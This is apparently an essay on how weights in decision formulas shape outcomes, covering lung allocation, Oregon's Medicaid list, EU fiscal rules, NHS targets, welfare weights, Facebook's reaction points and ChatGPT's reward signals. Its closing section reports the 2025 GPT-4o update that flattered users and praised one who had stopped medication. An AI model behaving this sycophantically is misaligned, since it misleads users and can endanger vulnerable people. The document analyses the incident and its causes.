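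The board's next change went in the other direction. Organisations that place organs had increasingly offered lungs to patients out of the official order, and the federal agency that oversees OPTN linked this to the new score. Some of these offers had practical reasons, such as a donor family's deadline, but the practice also weakened the formula's effect. Type O patients received 87 per cent of the type O donors' lungs allocated in order, compared with 78 per cent of those allocated out of order.

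In November 2025, the board used an emergency procedure to raise the weight on efficiency from 10 to 15. It reduced all the other weights in proportion, so blood type now counts for at most 4.72 points, according to OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*. OPTN's *Changes to the Lung Composite Allocation Score (CAS) Now in Effect* describes the change as a way to shorten journeys, simplify logistics and improve compliance.

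The evidence for this change was weaker than for the earlier one. According to the board's own meeting summary (OPTN, 2025), offers made out of order had already fallen almost to their earlier level, and the short timetable had limited the modelling. The International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation (ISHLT, 2026) objected that the lung committee had unanimously recommended no change and that the board acted before analysts had finished the modelling the committee wanted. Patients and transplant centres raised similar objections when public comment opened after the change.

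Published weights made it easy to act on a clear fault in 2023 and on a doubtful case in 2025. They also let opponents see which groups of patients had lost points.

### Oregon's ranking of treatments

OPTN kept its formula and changed the settings, but Oregon largely abandoned its formula. In 1989, the state decided to extend Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to more residents by covering fewer treatments. A commission had to rank more than 1,600 pairs of conditions and treatments, and the state would pay for as many as it could afford, starting from the top. The first draft, in May 1990, ranked them from lowest to highest by

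cost ÷ (gain in quality of life × years the gain lasts)

Before the programme started, the commission chose the formula, and a telephone survey of about 1,000 residents supplied the values for quality of life.

Hadorn (1991), in *Setting Health Care Priorities in Oregon*, gave the figures behind some of the strangest results. Capping a tooth cost about $38 and improved quality of life by 0.08 for 4 years. Surgery for an ectopic pregnancy, a condition that can kill the woman, cost $4,015 and improved it by 0.71 for 48 years. Both work out at just under $120 per year of full-quality life, so the formula valued one operation about as much as the 105 tooth cappings the state could buy for the same money. The draft ranked tooth capping one place higher.

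Some of the data were poor, but Hadorn argued that better data would not have solved the problem. People feel a strong duty to rescue someone whose life is in danger, and the formula gave that duty no weight. A supporter of the formula could reply that this sense of duty favours dramatic treatments over cheap ones that help many people.

The commission withdrew the draft and sorted treatments into 17 categories, such as those that prevent death and lead to full recovery. It ranked the categories using values that residents had expressed at 47 public meetings. Commissioners then manually moved many treatments whose positions looked unreasonable. *Oregon's Medicaid Ranking and Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1996) later found no clear relationship between a treatment's position and its estimated cost-effectiveness.

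In 1992, the federal government rejected Oregon's plan because its quality-of-life values might discriminate against people with disabilities. Oregon removed those values and started the programme in 1994. It kept revising the list for three decades. Under a 2022 agreement with the federal government, it was due to stop using the list at the start of 2027.

Anyone reading Oregon's 1990 draft could see that it ranked a tooth cap above a life-saving operation, so critics found the fault before any patient lost treatment. The fault in the lung score was harder to foresee because it depended on how thousands of patients and donors would match. Oregon's hand adjustments removed the absurd results, but readers of the later list could no longer work out how much cost, benefit or rescue had counted in each treatment's rank.

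### Creative accounting under European fiscal rules

Fiscal rules are easier to game than formulas that score patients by blood type, because a government can often change how it reports its finances. The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 limited European Union members' yearly deficits to 3 per cent of GDP and their public debt to 60 per cent. The deficit limit works like a weight that changes sharply at 3 per cent, since extra borrowing counts for little below that level and a great deal just above it. The usual argument for committing to such limits is that a government that can choose freely each year will be tempted to put off restraint.

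*Good, Bad or Ugly?* (Milesi-Ferretti, 2004) models a government that can meet a limit by improving its finances or by disguising them. The mix depends on how difficult each is, and disguise is easier when the budget is hard for outsiders to read. Suppose a government must lower its reported deficit by 1 percentage point. Real cuts of x points impose a burden of x² on it, and hiding h points imposes a burden of th², where t is higher for a more transparent budget. The government minimises the total burden by hiding 1/(1 + t) of a point, which is half a point if t is 1 and a quarter if t is 3. The same rule therefore produces more real restraint when the budget is more transparent.

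Von Hagen and Wolff (2006), in *What Do Deficits Tell Us About Debt?*, looked for signs that EU governments were under-reporting their deficits. A country's debt should rise each year by the amount of its deficit, apart from a remainder called the stock-flow adjustment. If a government with a true deficit of 4 per cent of GDP records 1 per cent as an investment in a state-owned company, it reports a deficit of 3 per cent, but its debt still rises by 4 per cent of GDP. The remainder also has legitimate causes, such as exchange rate changes that alter the value of foreign debt, but these should not make it systematically larger when reported deficits are smaller.

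Von Hagen and Wolff found that this kind of replacement appeared after the European rules took effect. It was strongest for the part of the deficit caused by recessions, when real cuts are most painful. Their evidence is a statistical pattern across countries, so it does not prove any particular adjustment was deceptive.

Other evidence suggests that the limit still affected real behaviour. *Bunching at 3 Percent* (Caselli and Wingender, 2018) compared actual deficits with an estimate of what they would have been without the rule. Large deficits were less common under the rule, but so were surpluses, and more countries ended up near 3 per cent. Governments seem to have treated the limit partly as a target.

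Italy's central government imposed fiscal rules on all municipalities in 1999 and relaxed them in 2001 for those with fewer than 5,000 residents. *Do Fiscal Rules Matter?* (Grembi, Nannicini and Troiano, 2016) compared towns just above and just below that size, before and after 2001. Towns that no longer had to follow the rules ran higher deficits, by roughly 2 per cent of their budgets, and charged lower taxes. The rules had therefore restrained borrowing, at least for small towns under a national government that could punish them. European institutions have less power over national governments than Italy's has over its towns.

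*Numerical Compliance with EU Fiscal Rules* (Larch, Malzubris and Santacroce, 2023) checked national figures from 1998 onwards against the rules and found that countries complied only a little more than half the time. A country that broke a rule might have borrowed even more without it, so non-compliance alone does not prove that the rule failed. *Do Fiscal Rules Constrain Fiscal Policy?* (Heinemann, Moessinger and Yeter, 2018) combined results from 30 studies and found that rules were associated with smaller deficits on average. The evidence was weaker in studies that allowed for the possibility that cautious governments are more likely to adopt rules.

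### Waiting-time targets in English hospitals

Between 2001 and 2005, the government gave every National Health Service trust in England, including hospitals and ambulance services, a rating of zero to three stars. The rating depended largely on waiting-time targets, and managers of trusts with zero stars risked losing their jobs. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) examined how trusts responded.

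Reported performance improved quickly. In 2002, 23 per cent of patients spent more than four hours in an emergency department, and by 2004 about 5 per cent did. But the reports were not fully reliable. In 2004–05, official figures showed 96 per cent of patients leaving within four hours, while an independent survey of patients showed 77 per cent. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside, because the four hours started only when they came in. In about a third of ambulance services, inspectors found that staff had altered response times to bring them under the eight-minute target for life-threatening calls.

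Trusts also met some targets honestly but let care that nobody measured get worse. The eye hospital in Bristol shortened the targeted waits for new patients by delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Doctors there estimated that at least 25 patients lost some of their sight as a result. The recommendation system in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model similarly drove every objective missing from its list as low as possible.

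Targets can still do more good than harm. *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2010) compared England with Scotland, which did not adopt the same regime of targets and sanctions. The paper found that the targets shortened waits for planned treatment in England, and found no sign that hospitals had neglected less closely monitored care or that patients left in worse health. Its measures might have missed local failures like the one in Bristol.

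In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2018) studied the four-hour target for emergency departments. Unusually many patients left just before four hours, and the researchers estimated how long these patients would have waited without the target. By their estimate, the target shortened affected patients' waits by about 19 minutes. It also distorted medical decisions, since doctors admitted more people to hospital, at extra cost, to meet it. Even so, affected patients were about 14 per cent less likely to die, and shorter waits seemed to explain this better than the extra admissions did. These estimates assume that, without the target, the number of patients leaving would have changed smoothly around the four-hour mark.

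## Welfare weights in official guidance and in past policy decisions

The lung score and the fiscal rules each govern one kind of decision. Governments also have to judge whether many unrelated policies, from flood defences to food safety rules, are worth their cost. The standard method, cost-benefit analysis, counts a dollar the same whoever gains or loses it. Some governments have published a formula that gives more weight to poorer people's dollars. Where no formula exists, economists can try to infer a government's weights from its past decisions.

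### A formula based on income

The usual formula is

weight = (reference income ÷ person's income)^ε

The reference income is often the national median, so a person with that income gets a weight of 1. Epsilon (ε) is the percentage by which the value of an extra dollar falls when income rises by 1 per cent. A person with half the reference income gets a weight of 2.0 if ε is 1 and about 2.6 if ε is 1.4.

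The table shows the weights for a median household income of $75,000, which is close to the American figure for 2022.

| Household income | ε = 0.6 | ε = 1 | ε = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | 1.93 | 3.00 | 4.66 |
| $50,000 | 1.28 | 1.50 | 1.76 |
| $75,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| $200,000 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| $400,000 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| $1,000,000 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

The choice of ε changes the weights little near the median but a lot at the extremes. The Americans in Capozza and Srinivasan's experiment gave weights equivalent to an ε between 0.3 and 0.6, so even the ε in the first column is at the top of their range.

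### Official weights in the United States

In November 2023, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) included this formula in a footnote in Circular A-4, its guidance to federal agencies on analysing regulations. OMB set ε at 1.4 and used the US median as the reference income, but let agencies choose whether to use the formula. According to Febrizio, Hay and Xie, in *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, OMB had published a draft for comment that April, the first proposed revision since 2003.

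The weights could easily change a decision. Suppose a regulation costs median households $100 million. Without weights, its benefits must exceed $100 million, whoever receives them. With OMB's weights, $21.5 million in benefits is enough if it goes to households with incomes of $25,000, but households with incomes of $400,000 would have to gain more than $1 billion.

OMB said it chose 1.4 after considering six lines of evidence. One study that combined many earlier estimates arrived at 1.6, but OMB rejected that figure because the study counted 75 estimates twice. Critics complained that OMB did not explain how it combined the remaining evidence, so nobody could reproduce the result. With an ε of 1.6, a household on $25,000 would have had a weight of 5.8 instead of 4.66.

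In its final circular, OMB made an exception for reductions in the risk of death, telling agencies not to weight them by income. Agencies value these reductions at the same rate for everyone, about $12 million for each death a policy is expected to prevent. Weighting by income would have valued preventing a death at $56 million among households with incomes of $25,000 and at $320,000 among those with incomes of $1 million. OMB reasoned that richer people would pay more for safety, so a uniform value already favours the poor by the right amount.

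This reasoning is exactly right only if the amount people will pay for safety rises by 1.4 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in income. If it rises by just 1 per cent, a person with half the median income would pay half as much as the median person for the same safety, and multiplying that by a weight of 2.64 gives 1.32 times the median person's amount. By OMB's logic, this person's safety should then count for 32 per cent more than the median person's, but a uniform value counts them equally. The exception matters because lower risks of death account for most of the measured benefits of federal regulation.

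One of OMB's peer reviewers urged the agency to abandon the weights, and predicted in 2023 that any Republican or centrist Democratic administration would remove them. Every past president of the Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis and two recent editors of its journal signed a letter against the weights.

On 31 January 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14192, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (Federal Register, 2025), which instructs OMB's director to revoke the 2023 circular and restore the 2003 version (Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents, 2025). OMB did so in February (Dudley, 2025). The official weights had lasted about fifteen months. Although they were fixed, a new president could remove them with one order, so they offered little of the commitment that Kydland and Prescott had in mind.

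### Britain's Green Book

The Green Book, the UK Treasury's guide to appraising policies, has used this kind of weight for longer. The 2003 edition in effect set ε at 1. The 2018 edition raised it to 1.3, which increased the weight at half the median income from 2 to about 2.5.

The Treasury issued a new edition in February 2026, and the discount rate, which determines how much future benefits count today, came under review in the same year. The discount rate also depends on ε. If people will be richer in the future, an extra pound will be worth less to them, just as it is worth less to a rich person now. The Green Book's long-standing rate of 3.5 per cent came from the sum

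1.5 + (ε × 2)

where 2 per cent is the expected growth in consumption per head and ε is 1. The other 1.5 per cent covers impatience and the risk of catastrophe. From 2018, therefore, the guidance used an ε of 1.3 to compare rich and poor people alive today and an ε of 1 to compare present and future people. Using 1.3 for both would have raised the discount rate to 4.1 per cent and cut the present value of £100 in thirty years' time from about £36 to £30. There may be good reasons to treat the two comparisons differently, but a reader who saw only the figure of 3.5 per cent would not know that anyone had made that choice.

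### Whether to weight at all

Opponents of the weights want cost-benefit analysis to measure only efficiency. Analysts would add up what people would pay for a policy, subtract what it costs, and report separately who gains and who loses. Opponents argue that society has never agreed on a set of weights, so OMB's figures expressed the views of one administration. President Biden had promised not to raise taxes on households with incomes below $400,000, yet his administration's formula counted a dollar at that income as less than 10 cents.

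They also argue that weighted analysis is a wasteful way to help the poor. Suppose a household with an income of $25,000 owns a house worth $25,000. With a weight of 4.66, an agency could justify spending about $116,400 to protect the house from a flood. If the agency instead gave the owner $70,700 in cash and let the flood come, the owner would be $45,700 better off even after losing the house, and taxpayers would save $45,700. The argument is weaker if the owner would not actually receive the cash.

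Supporters reply that ignoring income leaves out a known fact, that extra income is worth less to people who already have more. The Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, describes this omission as an empirical flaw in much modern cost-benefit analysis. Equitable Growth (2023), another think tank, cites a 2019 proposal to restrict eligibility for food assistance. The official analysis listed billions of dollars in lost benefits only as a "transfer" to the federal government. Without weights, a transfer nets to zero because the government gains what families lose. If the families have half the median income and the taxpayers who gain have the median income, an ε of 1.4 turns each $100 transferred into a net loss of $164.

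The two sides disagree partly about what kind of number ε is. Supporters treat it as measuring how much people benefit from money, like the "utility-weights" that some economists accept in cost-benefit analysis. Opponents point out that economists can measure how one person's choices change with income, but cannot directly compare how much two people benefit from a dollar. OMB's formula assumes that everyone with the same income benefits equally from a dollar.

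Leaving out the weights is still a choice, however. The efficiency test goes back to the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, who proposed that a policy is efficient if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. Hendren (2020) points out in *Measuring economic efficiency using inverse-optimum weights* that this test is mathematically the same as giving everybody a weight of 1. Kaldor and Hicks could claim to avoid comparisons between people because compensation would leave everyone better off, but governments usually don't pay it.

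Paying compensation would also cost something, because taxes and benefits change how much people earn. Hendren estimates these costs from US tax returns for 2012. A $1 tax cut for the highest earners costs the government only about $0.65, because they respond by earning more and paying tax on it. Giving $1 more to low earners through a tax credit costs about $1.15, because some people adjust their earnings to receive a larger credit. Hendren therefore argues that efficiency alone requires weights that fall from about 1.15 for the lowest earners to 0.65 for the highest.

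For example, suppose a regulation would give poor households $100 and cost rich households $150. It fails the unweighted test by $50. Delivering the same $100 through a tax credit would cost the government $115, and raising that money from the highest earners would make them about $177 worse off. The regulation is the cheaper way to help, and it passes with Hendren's weights because the weighted benefit is $115 and the weighted cost is $97.50.

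The same figures support the opponents' complaint about waste. Under OMB's weights, a regulation could cost households earning $400,000 up to $4,850 for every $100 it gave to households earning $25,000 and still pass a cost-benefit test, even though the tax system could deliver the same $100 for roughly $177 from the rich. A supporter can answer that a cheaper transfer helps nobody if Congress will not pass it. The right weights for a regulation therefore depend partly on what else the government is likely to do.

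### Working backwards from the tax schedule

Hendren's weights are also those under which a government would consider the existing tax schedule the best one available. Economists call this way of finding weights the inverse-optimum method because it reverses the usual problem of finding the best taxes for given weights. It is a form of revealed preference based on choices made by legislators rather than directly by taxpayers.

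The researcher first collects the distribution of incomes and the tax rate at each income. The researcher then assumes an elasticity of taxable income, e, the percentage by which people's reported income rises when the share they keep of each extra dollar rises by 1 per cent. Finally, the researcher looks for weights at which no small change in taxes would be an improvement.

The calculation is simplest for the highest earners. Suppose the government raises the top tax rate, τ, by enough to collect another $1 from them if nobody changed their behaviour. Some of them will earn or report less, so the government loses part of that dollar:

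a × e × τ/(1 − τ)

Here a describes how quickly the number of people falls as income rises, and is lower in countries with more very high incomes. What remains must equal the weight, g, on a dollar in a top earner's hands:

g = 1 − a × e × τ/(1 − τ)

If g were lower than this, the government would do better to raise the rate, and if it were higher, to cut it.

Lockwood and Weinzierl (2016), in *Positive and Normative Judgments Implicit in U.S. Tax Policy*, quote an example from Peter Diamond and Emmanuel Saez. With an American top tax rate of 42.5 per cent, an elasticity of 0.25 and a Pareto parameter of about 1.5, the implied weight on the highest earners is 0.72. At the same tax rate, an elasticity of 0.9 implies a weight of zero. To infer the weight from a tax rate, a researcher therefore also needs to know how strongly the government believed people would respond to taxes.

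### Weights inferred from three countries' taxes

Lockwood and Weinzierl applied the method to US income taxes from 1979 to 2010, assuming an elasticity of 0.3. With the population average set to 1, they found weights above 0.6 on the top 1 per cent in 1990, 2000 and 2010, similar to Hendren's estimate from more detailed data. The weights hardly differed among households in the bottom 80 per cent. Economists who work on optimal taxes usually assume weights that fall much more steeply with income. If ε is 1, the weight on an average member of the top 1 per cent in 2007 was about 4 per cent of the weight on the median family.

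The inferred weight on high earners also rose sharply between 1980 and 1990. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 cut the top rate on earnings from 50 to 28 per cent. The calculation may overstate the rise in the weight, because the Act also removed deductions that had let high earners avoid the old rate. If they were paying less than 50 per cent on extra income, the true weight in 1980 was higher than calculated.

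The year the weights come from can change the result of later analyses. Lockwood and Weinzierl asked how much economic growth Americans would have given up between 1979 and 2010 to have everyone's income grow at the same rate. The answer is 4.3 per cent of growth with the 2010 weights and about three times as much with the 1980 weights. Hendren got 15 to 20 per cent by comparing actual growth with equal gains in dollars, which would have reduced inequality. Lockwood and Weinzierl got 15 per cent when they copied that approach, so the choice of comparison mattered about as much as the choice of weights.

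Bastani and Lundberg (2017), in *Political preferences for redistribution in Sweden*, studied Swedish taxes from 1971 to 2012 using an elasticity of 0.2. They found a negative weight on the highest earners in every year, ranging from about −6 to −0.2. In 1982, the effective top rate, including consumption taxes and social contributions, reached 91 per cent. With *a* = 3.5, roughly the Swedish value, the formula gives 1 − 3.5 × 0.2 × 0.91/0.09, or about −6. Taken literally, a negative weight means the government was giving up revenue to make the rich poorer, since a lower rate would have raised more money and left high earners better off. The weight settled near −1 after tax reforms in 1990 and 1991.

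Jacobs, Jongen and Zoutman (2017), in *Revealed social preferences of Dutch political parties*, inferred welfare weights from party manifestos instead of laws. Before each national election in the Netherlands, the main parties submit detailed tax plans to CPB, an official forecasting bureau, which publishes their expected effects. Jacobs and colleagues used four parties' plans for the 2002 election. As expected, the two left-wing parties gave more weight to the poor and less to the rich than the two right-wing parties. But all four gave middle earners more weight than the working poor, and none moved far from the existing system. On a measure of how much the weights varied, three parties differed from the existing system by 2 to 5 per cent and the Socialist Party by 14 per cent.

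| Taxes studied | Assumed elasticity | Weight on the highest earners | Pattern below the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2012 (Hendren) | 0.3 for most taxpayers | 0.65 | Highest at the bottom, about 1.15 |
| United States, 1990 to 2010 (Lockwood and Weinzierl) | 0.3 | Above 0.6 | Nearly flat up to the 80th percentile |
| Sweden, 1971 to 2012 (Bastani and Lundberg) | 0.2 | −6 to −0.2 | High for people out of work; among workers, usually highest near the middle |
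| Dutch party plans, 2002 (Jacobs and colleagues) | About 0.25 | Close to zero or slightly negative | Highest for middle earners |

Some inferred weights cannot be anyone's considered view. The Dutch Socialist Party proposed to withdraw a child subsidy completely at an income of €90,000. The method therefore implies that the party cared much more about families just below that income than about families just above it. More likely, the party wanted to stop paying the subsidy to well-off families and picked a round number.

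The weight on a group can also change when policy towards that group does not. In Sweden, the weight on people living on welfare benefits varied between 1.6 and 3.3 while benefit levels stayed fairly stable. Bastani and Lundberg attribute most of the variation to tax reforms and changes in how many people worked.

### Changed values, changed beliefs or political power

Inferred weights may change over time or look implausible for at least three reasons. Voters or politicians may hold different values than economists expect. They may hold ordinary values but believe that taxes affect behaviour more or less than economists think. Or the tax system may serve people with political influence. Lockwood and Weinzierl present the American results as a "trilemma": at least one of three common assumptions must be wrong, namely that tax policy reflects society's values, that society holds conventional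 beliefs about behaviour, and that society gives the very rich almost no weight.

Changed beliefs do not explain the American results well. The weight on the top 1 per cent would have been close to zero after 1986 only if people believed the elasticity was 1 or more. The Congressional Budget Office used elasticities between 0.1 and 0.4 from 1978 to 2012. Some academics reported elasticities above 1 for high earners around the time of the 1986 reform, but later research attributed much of this response to changes in when people received or reported their income. Lockwood and Weinzierl found no direct evidence of what the public believed.

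Beliefs could explain more in Sweden, where the 91 per cent rate would have been consistent with a weight of zero on the rich if politicians had believed the elasticity was about 0.03. By the end of the 1980s, the government committee that prepared the 1991 tax reform had settled on 0.25 to 0.3, and top rates then fell towards the level that would raise the most revenue. Bastani and Lundberg suggest that politicians may have come to understand the costs of high taxes better. They also consider it possible that politicians valued equality enough to give up revenue for it, which tax records alone cannot rule out.

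The Dutch case is the best evidence for political motives, because CPB evaluated all the plans with the same elasticities and the parties largely accepted its figures. Raising or lowering those elasticities by half did not remove the extra weight on middle earners, though the lower values made the weights on the rich positive. Jacobs and colleagues argue that parties compete for the many voters in the middle and avoid radical plans because they must form a coalition afterwards. They call their results "political weights" because a party may propose a tax cut for middle earners to win an election without believing that those people deserve it most.

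Opinion polls offer some support for the same explanation in the United States. In Gallup polls from 1992 to 2014, a clear majority of Americans said that people with high incomes paid too little tax. But when Lockwood and Weinzierl asked 200 people the question online, the share who said "too little" was much lower among those who were first shown how much federal income tax each income group paid. The experiment had only about 50 people in each version, but it suggests that the polls partly measured what people knew about taxes.

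If political influence shaped the taxes, using the inferred weights in other policies would spread its effects. A government that used the Dutch weights to plan hospitals and roads would favour middle earners there too. The weights also can't be used to judge the tax schedule they came from, because they are calculated to make that schedule look ideal.

### Who gets priority and who is valued

Income taxes affect everyone, and researchers have to assume how people respond. A programme that began with a randomised trial gives them better evidence. *What Do Policies Value?* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) examines PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that started in 1997 and paid poor families an average of about $20 a month. Within poor villages, officials ranked households by a poverty score and paid those who ranked high enough. Indigenous households tended to rank higher than others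 with the same income, size, education and age of household head.

A group may rank high because officials valued it more or because it benefited more. Suppose a payment would improve household A's life by 30 points and household B's by 10, and the programme ranks A first. Any weight on A above a third of the weight on B would produce this ranking, including equal weights. If the programme ranked B first, its weight on B would have to be more than three times its weight on A.

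Björkegren and colleagues therefore made their estimate in two steps. They first measured how much different kinds of household benefited, using the fact that 320 villages chosen at random joined the programme in 1998 and 186 others had to wait until 2000. They measured gains in consumption, children's health and school attendance. In the second step, they looked for the weights that made the actual ranking most probable. They assumed that the value of paying a household was

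w × (b₁ × consumption gain + b₂ × health gain + b₃ × schooling gain + 1)

where w is the weight on that kind of household, each b is the weight on an outcome, and the 1 stands for the value of giving the money whatever its measured effects. The statistical model extends the logistic formula used for reward models from pairs of options to a full ranking.

If the benefits are left out, the ranking appears to favour indigenous households strongly, by about 61 on a scale where small numbers are roughly percentages. But these households also gained more consumption from the payments. Once Björkegren and colleagues allowed for this, the weight on indigenous households was about 17 per cent lower than on others (plausible range 4 to 23 per cent). It is less certain that the weight was lower than this range suggests, because some alternative versions of the analysis, such as one that measured consumption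 in pesos instead of proportional changes, put a higher weight on indigenous households. Even then, the difference was much smaller than the ranking alone implies. The safer conclusion is that most or all of the priority for indigenous households reflected larger benefits.

The second step works only with an "exclusion restriction", an assumption that some characteristics affect how much a household benefits but not how much officials value that household. Without one, the weights on households alone could explain any ranking, and the data would not show which outcomes mattered. Björkegren and colleagues used details of household composition, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34. If two families match on income, size, education, age and ethnicity, but the one with more young women would gain more consumption and ranks higher, they treat this as evidence that the programme valued consumption.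 That inference would be wrong if officials ranked the family higher because they wanted to favour young women for their own sake.

The first ranking also depended on officials' beliefs, since they designed it without the trial's results. They may have meant to favour indigenous households without knowing how much those households would gain. Björkegren and colleagues present the method as an audit that lets officials see which values fit their decisions and then correct the policy.

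Mexico changed the poverty score in 2003. Björkegren and colleagues worked out the weights implied by the new version and compared both versions with the answers of 429 Mexican residents they surveyed in 2023. Positive numbers below mean more weight, and small values are again approximate percentages.

| Characteristic of the household | Original score | 2003 score | Residents in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
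| Indigenous | −17 | +6 | +7 |
| Income 10 per cent higher | −1.9 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| One more member | +10 | +9 | +2 |
| Head finished middle school | −73 | −42 | −7 |

On all four characteristics, the revised score was closer to what residents said two decades later. This does not show that officials listened to the public, and opinions may have changed by 2023. But comparing the two lists of scoring criteria would not have revealed how close each version came to residents' views, because the criteria don't show who benefits.

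The same estimates can help officials before they choose a ranking. Officials who cared only about school attendance would give priority to richer and smaller families, whose children's attendance responded most to the payments. Björkegren and colleagues estimate that missed school days would then fall from 0.169 to 0.146 per child per month. With equal weights on all households, the programme would have given indigenous families even more priority than it did.

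## Reports from deployed feeds, chatbots and coding assistants

Björkegren and colleagues had to infer a Mexican programme's values from the order in which it paid people. Technology companies write many weights directly into code, but outsiders usually learn about them only from leaks or the companies' own accounts. Such accounts exist for Facebook's news feed, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Cursor's coding assistant. All three combine user feedback with weights that staff chose.

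### Facebook's points for reactions

In late 2017, Facebook's users were liking, commenting on and resharing posts less than before. The company responded with a score called "meaningful social interactions", which gave each kind of interaction a fixed number of points and helped decide which posts people saw. Metz reconstructs the score's history from internal documents in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. Staff built the first version in just over a month, and Facebook announced it on 11 January 2018.

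| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment counted as significant if it contained at least five different words or symbols. Facebook could then multiply the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

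Staff chose these numbers, but users influenced them before launch. Facebook asked more than 69,000 people in five countries which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. Respondents cared more about who was interacting with them than about the type of interaction. Even so, a five-word comment from a stranger earned 9 points, the same as nine likes from people whose interactions counted in full.

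Staff also ran experiments in which some posts received a few extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts people would write. The experiments measured what kept people posting. This was the company's problem in late 2017, but it was not necessarily what users found meaningful. Jenna Burrell, of the research group Data & Society, told Metz that the research looked quite limited, because the internal note did not mention asking users about the content of posts or comments.

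Facebook had counted each emoji reaction as five likes since 2017, according to The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show*. It reasoned that people who took the extra step of choosing an emoji had a stronger impression of the post, according to Nieman Lab's (2021) summary of *Washington Post* reporting. But Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had encouraged people to use the angry face on posts they disliked, and doing so raised a post as much as five likes did.

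Early on, one Facebook employee asked whether the new weight would favour controversial posts over agreeable ones, and another warned of spam and clickbait. In November 2018, a researcher at the company found that links to BuzzFeed and other popular publishers got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and predicted that some publishers would exploit this. In 2019, Facebook's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxic content or low-quality news.

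Political parties had also adapted. According to an internal note from April 2019, parties in several European countries complained that Facebook now rewarded provocative posts. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had pushed the negative share of its posts from half to 80 per cent. The parties had a motive to blame Facebook for their own choices, but their account is consistent with the incentive Facebook had created. Like the families in Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example, they changed their behaviour once they understood what the system would do.

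Facebook took much longer to fix the problem than to diagnose it. In 2019 it considered a proposal to lower the weight on reactions but dropped it at the last moment. That December, all reactions still had the same weight, although an employee pointed out that people in Myanmar took a "haha" on a serious post as an insult. In 2020 the company cut the angry face's weight to 1.5 points, and that September it told staff the weight would fall to zero around 1 October. By then the angry face had added to posts' scores for about three years. While choosing between weights of 0 and 0.5, staff asked the communications team which would be more "externally defendable".

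After Facebook cut the emoji's weight to zero, company data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, while their activity on Facebook did not fall. If the cut caused these results, the old weight had been causing harm without increasing activity. But Facebook had planned other changes for about the same date, including new weights for the other emojis and a filter for single-character comments, so the results do not isolate the effect of that one weight.

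Some commentators thought the press had singled out anger unfairly. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* argues that Facebook raised the weight on all the new emojis and that the consequences were unintended. The Cato Institute, an American think tank, points out that people used "love" about 25 to 30 times as often as "angry". Because the weights were equal, "love" contributed 25 to 30 times as many points across the site. But the feed ranks individual posts, so a rare reaction can still decide which posts rise if it is concentrated on a few of them. A post with 100 angry faces got the same 500 points as one with 100 hearts.

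Facebook set no upper limit on scores, which undermined another safeguard. When its systems classified a post as bad, they could halve the post's score. But a few posts had scores as high as a billion, and half a billion was still enough to put them at the top of a feed.

By the company's own measures, the new score at first increased interactions, daily users, revenue and the time people spent on their feeds. But by April 2018 it was reducing the number of people in India who used Facebook daily on Android phones, and by the end of September the company had switched to a mixture with more video in 11 countries. In early 2019, about a year after the points were fixed, the ranking team concluded that optimising for the score no longer served Facebook's own goal of getting people to visit more often.

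### ChatGPT's reward for approval

Facebook used reactions to rank people's posts, while OpenAI used them to train the model that writes ChatGPT's answers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company updates its models by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, including ones for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. The relative weights on these signals shape how the model behaves.

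In April 2025, OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Changes that are harmless on their own can combine badly. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 2 points below an honest one. A reward for thumbs-up adds 1.5 points to the flattering answer, and another change adds 1. With only one of these changes, the honest answer still leads, by 0.5 or 1 point. With both, the flattering answer leads by 0.5, even though the primary signal is unchanged.

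The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects users' reports of this behaviour. In one, a user told ChatGPT about stopping medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, and it replied that it was proud of the user for speaking the truth. Such behaviour fits the finding by Cheng and colleagues that people rate agreeable answers more highly.

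Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its standard evaluations, which looked good, and an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small group of users and compared their responses with other users'. The group seemed to like it. OpenAI's A/B tests partly measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model that had learned to win those ratings would probably do well on them, so the test was a poor check on this reward.

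Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, though they worried more about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before deployment, even though its Model Spec, a public statement of how its models should behave, discourages it. The company gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' doubts and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

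OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, it could see from early use and internal signals, including user feedback, that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The fault lasted about five days, far less than Facebook's, but OpenAI estimated that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

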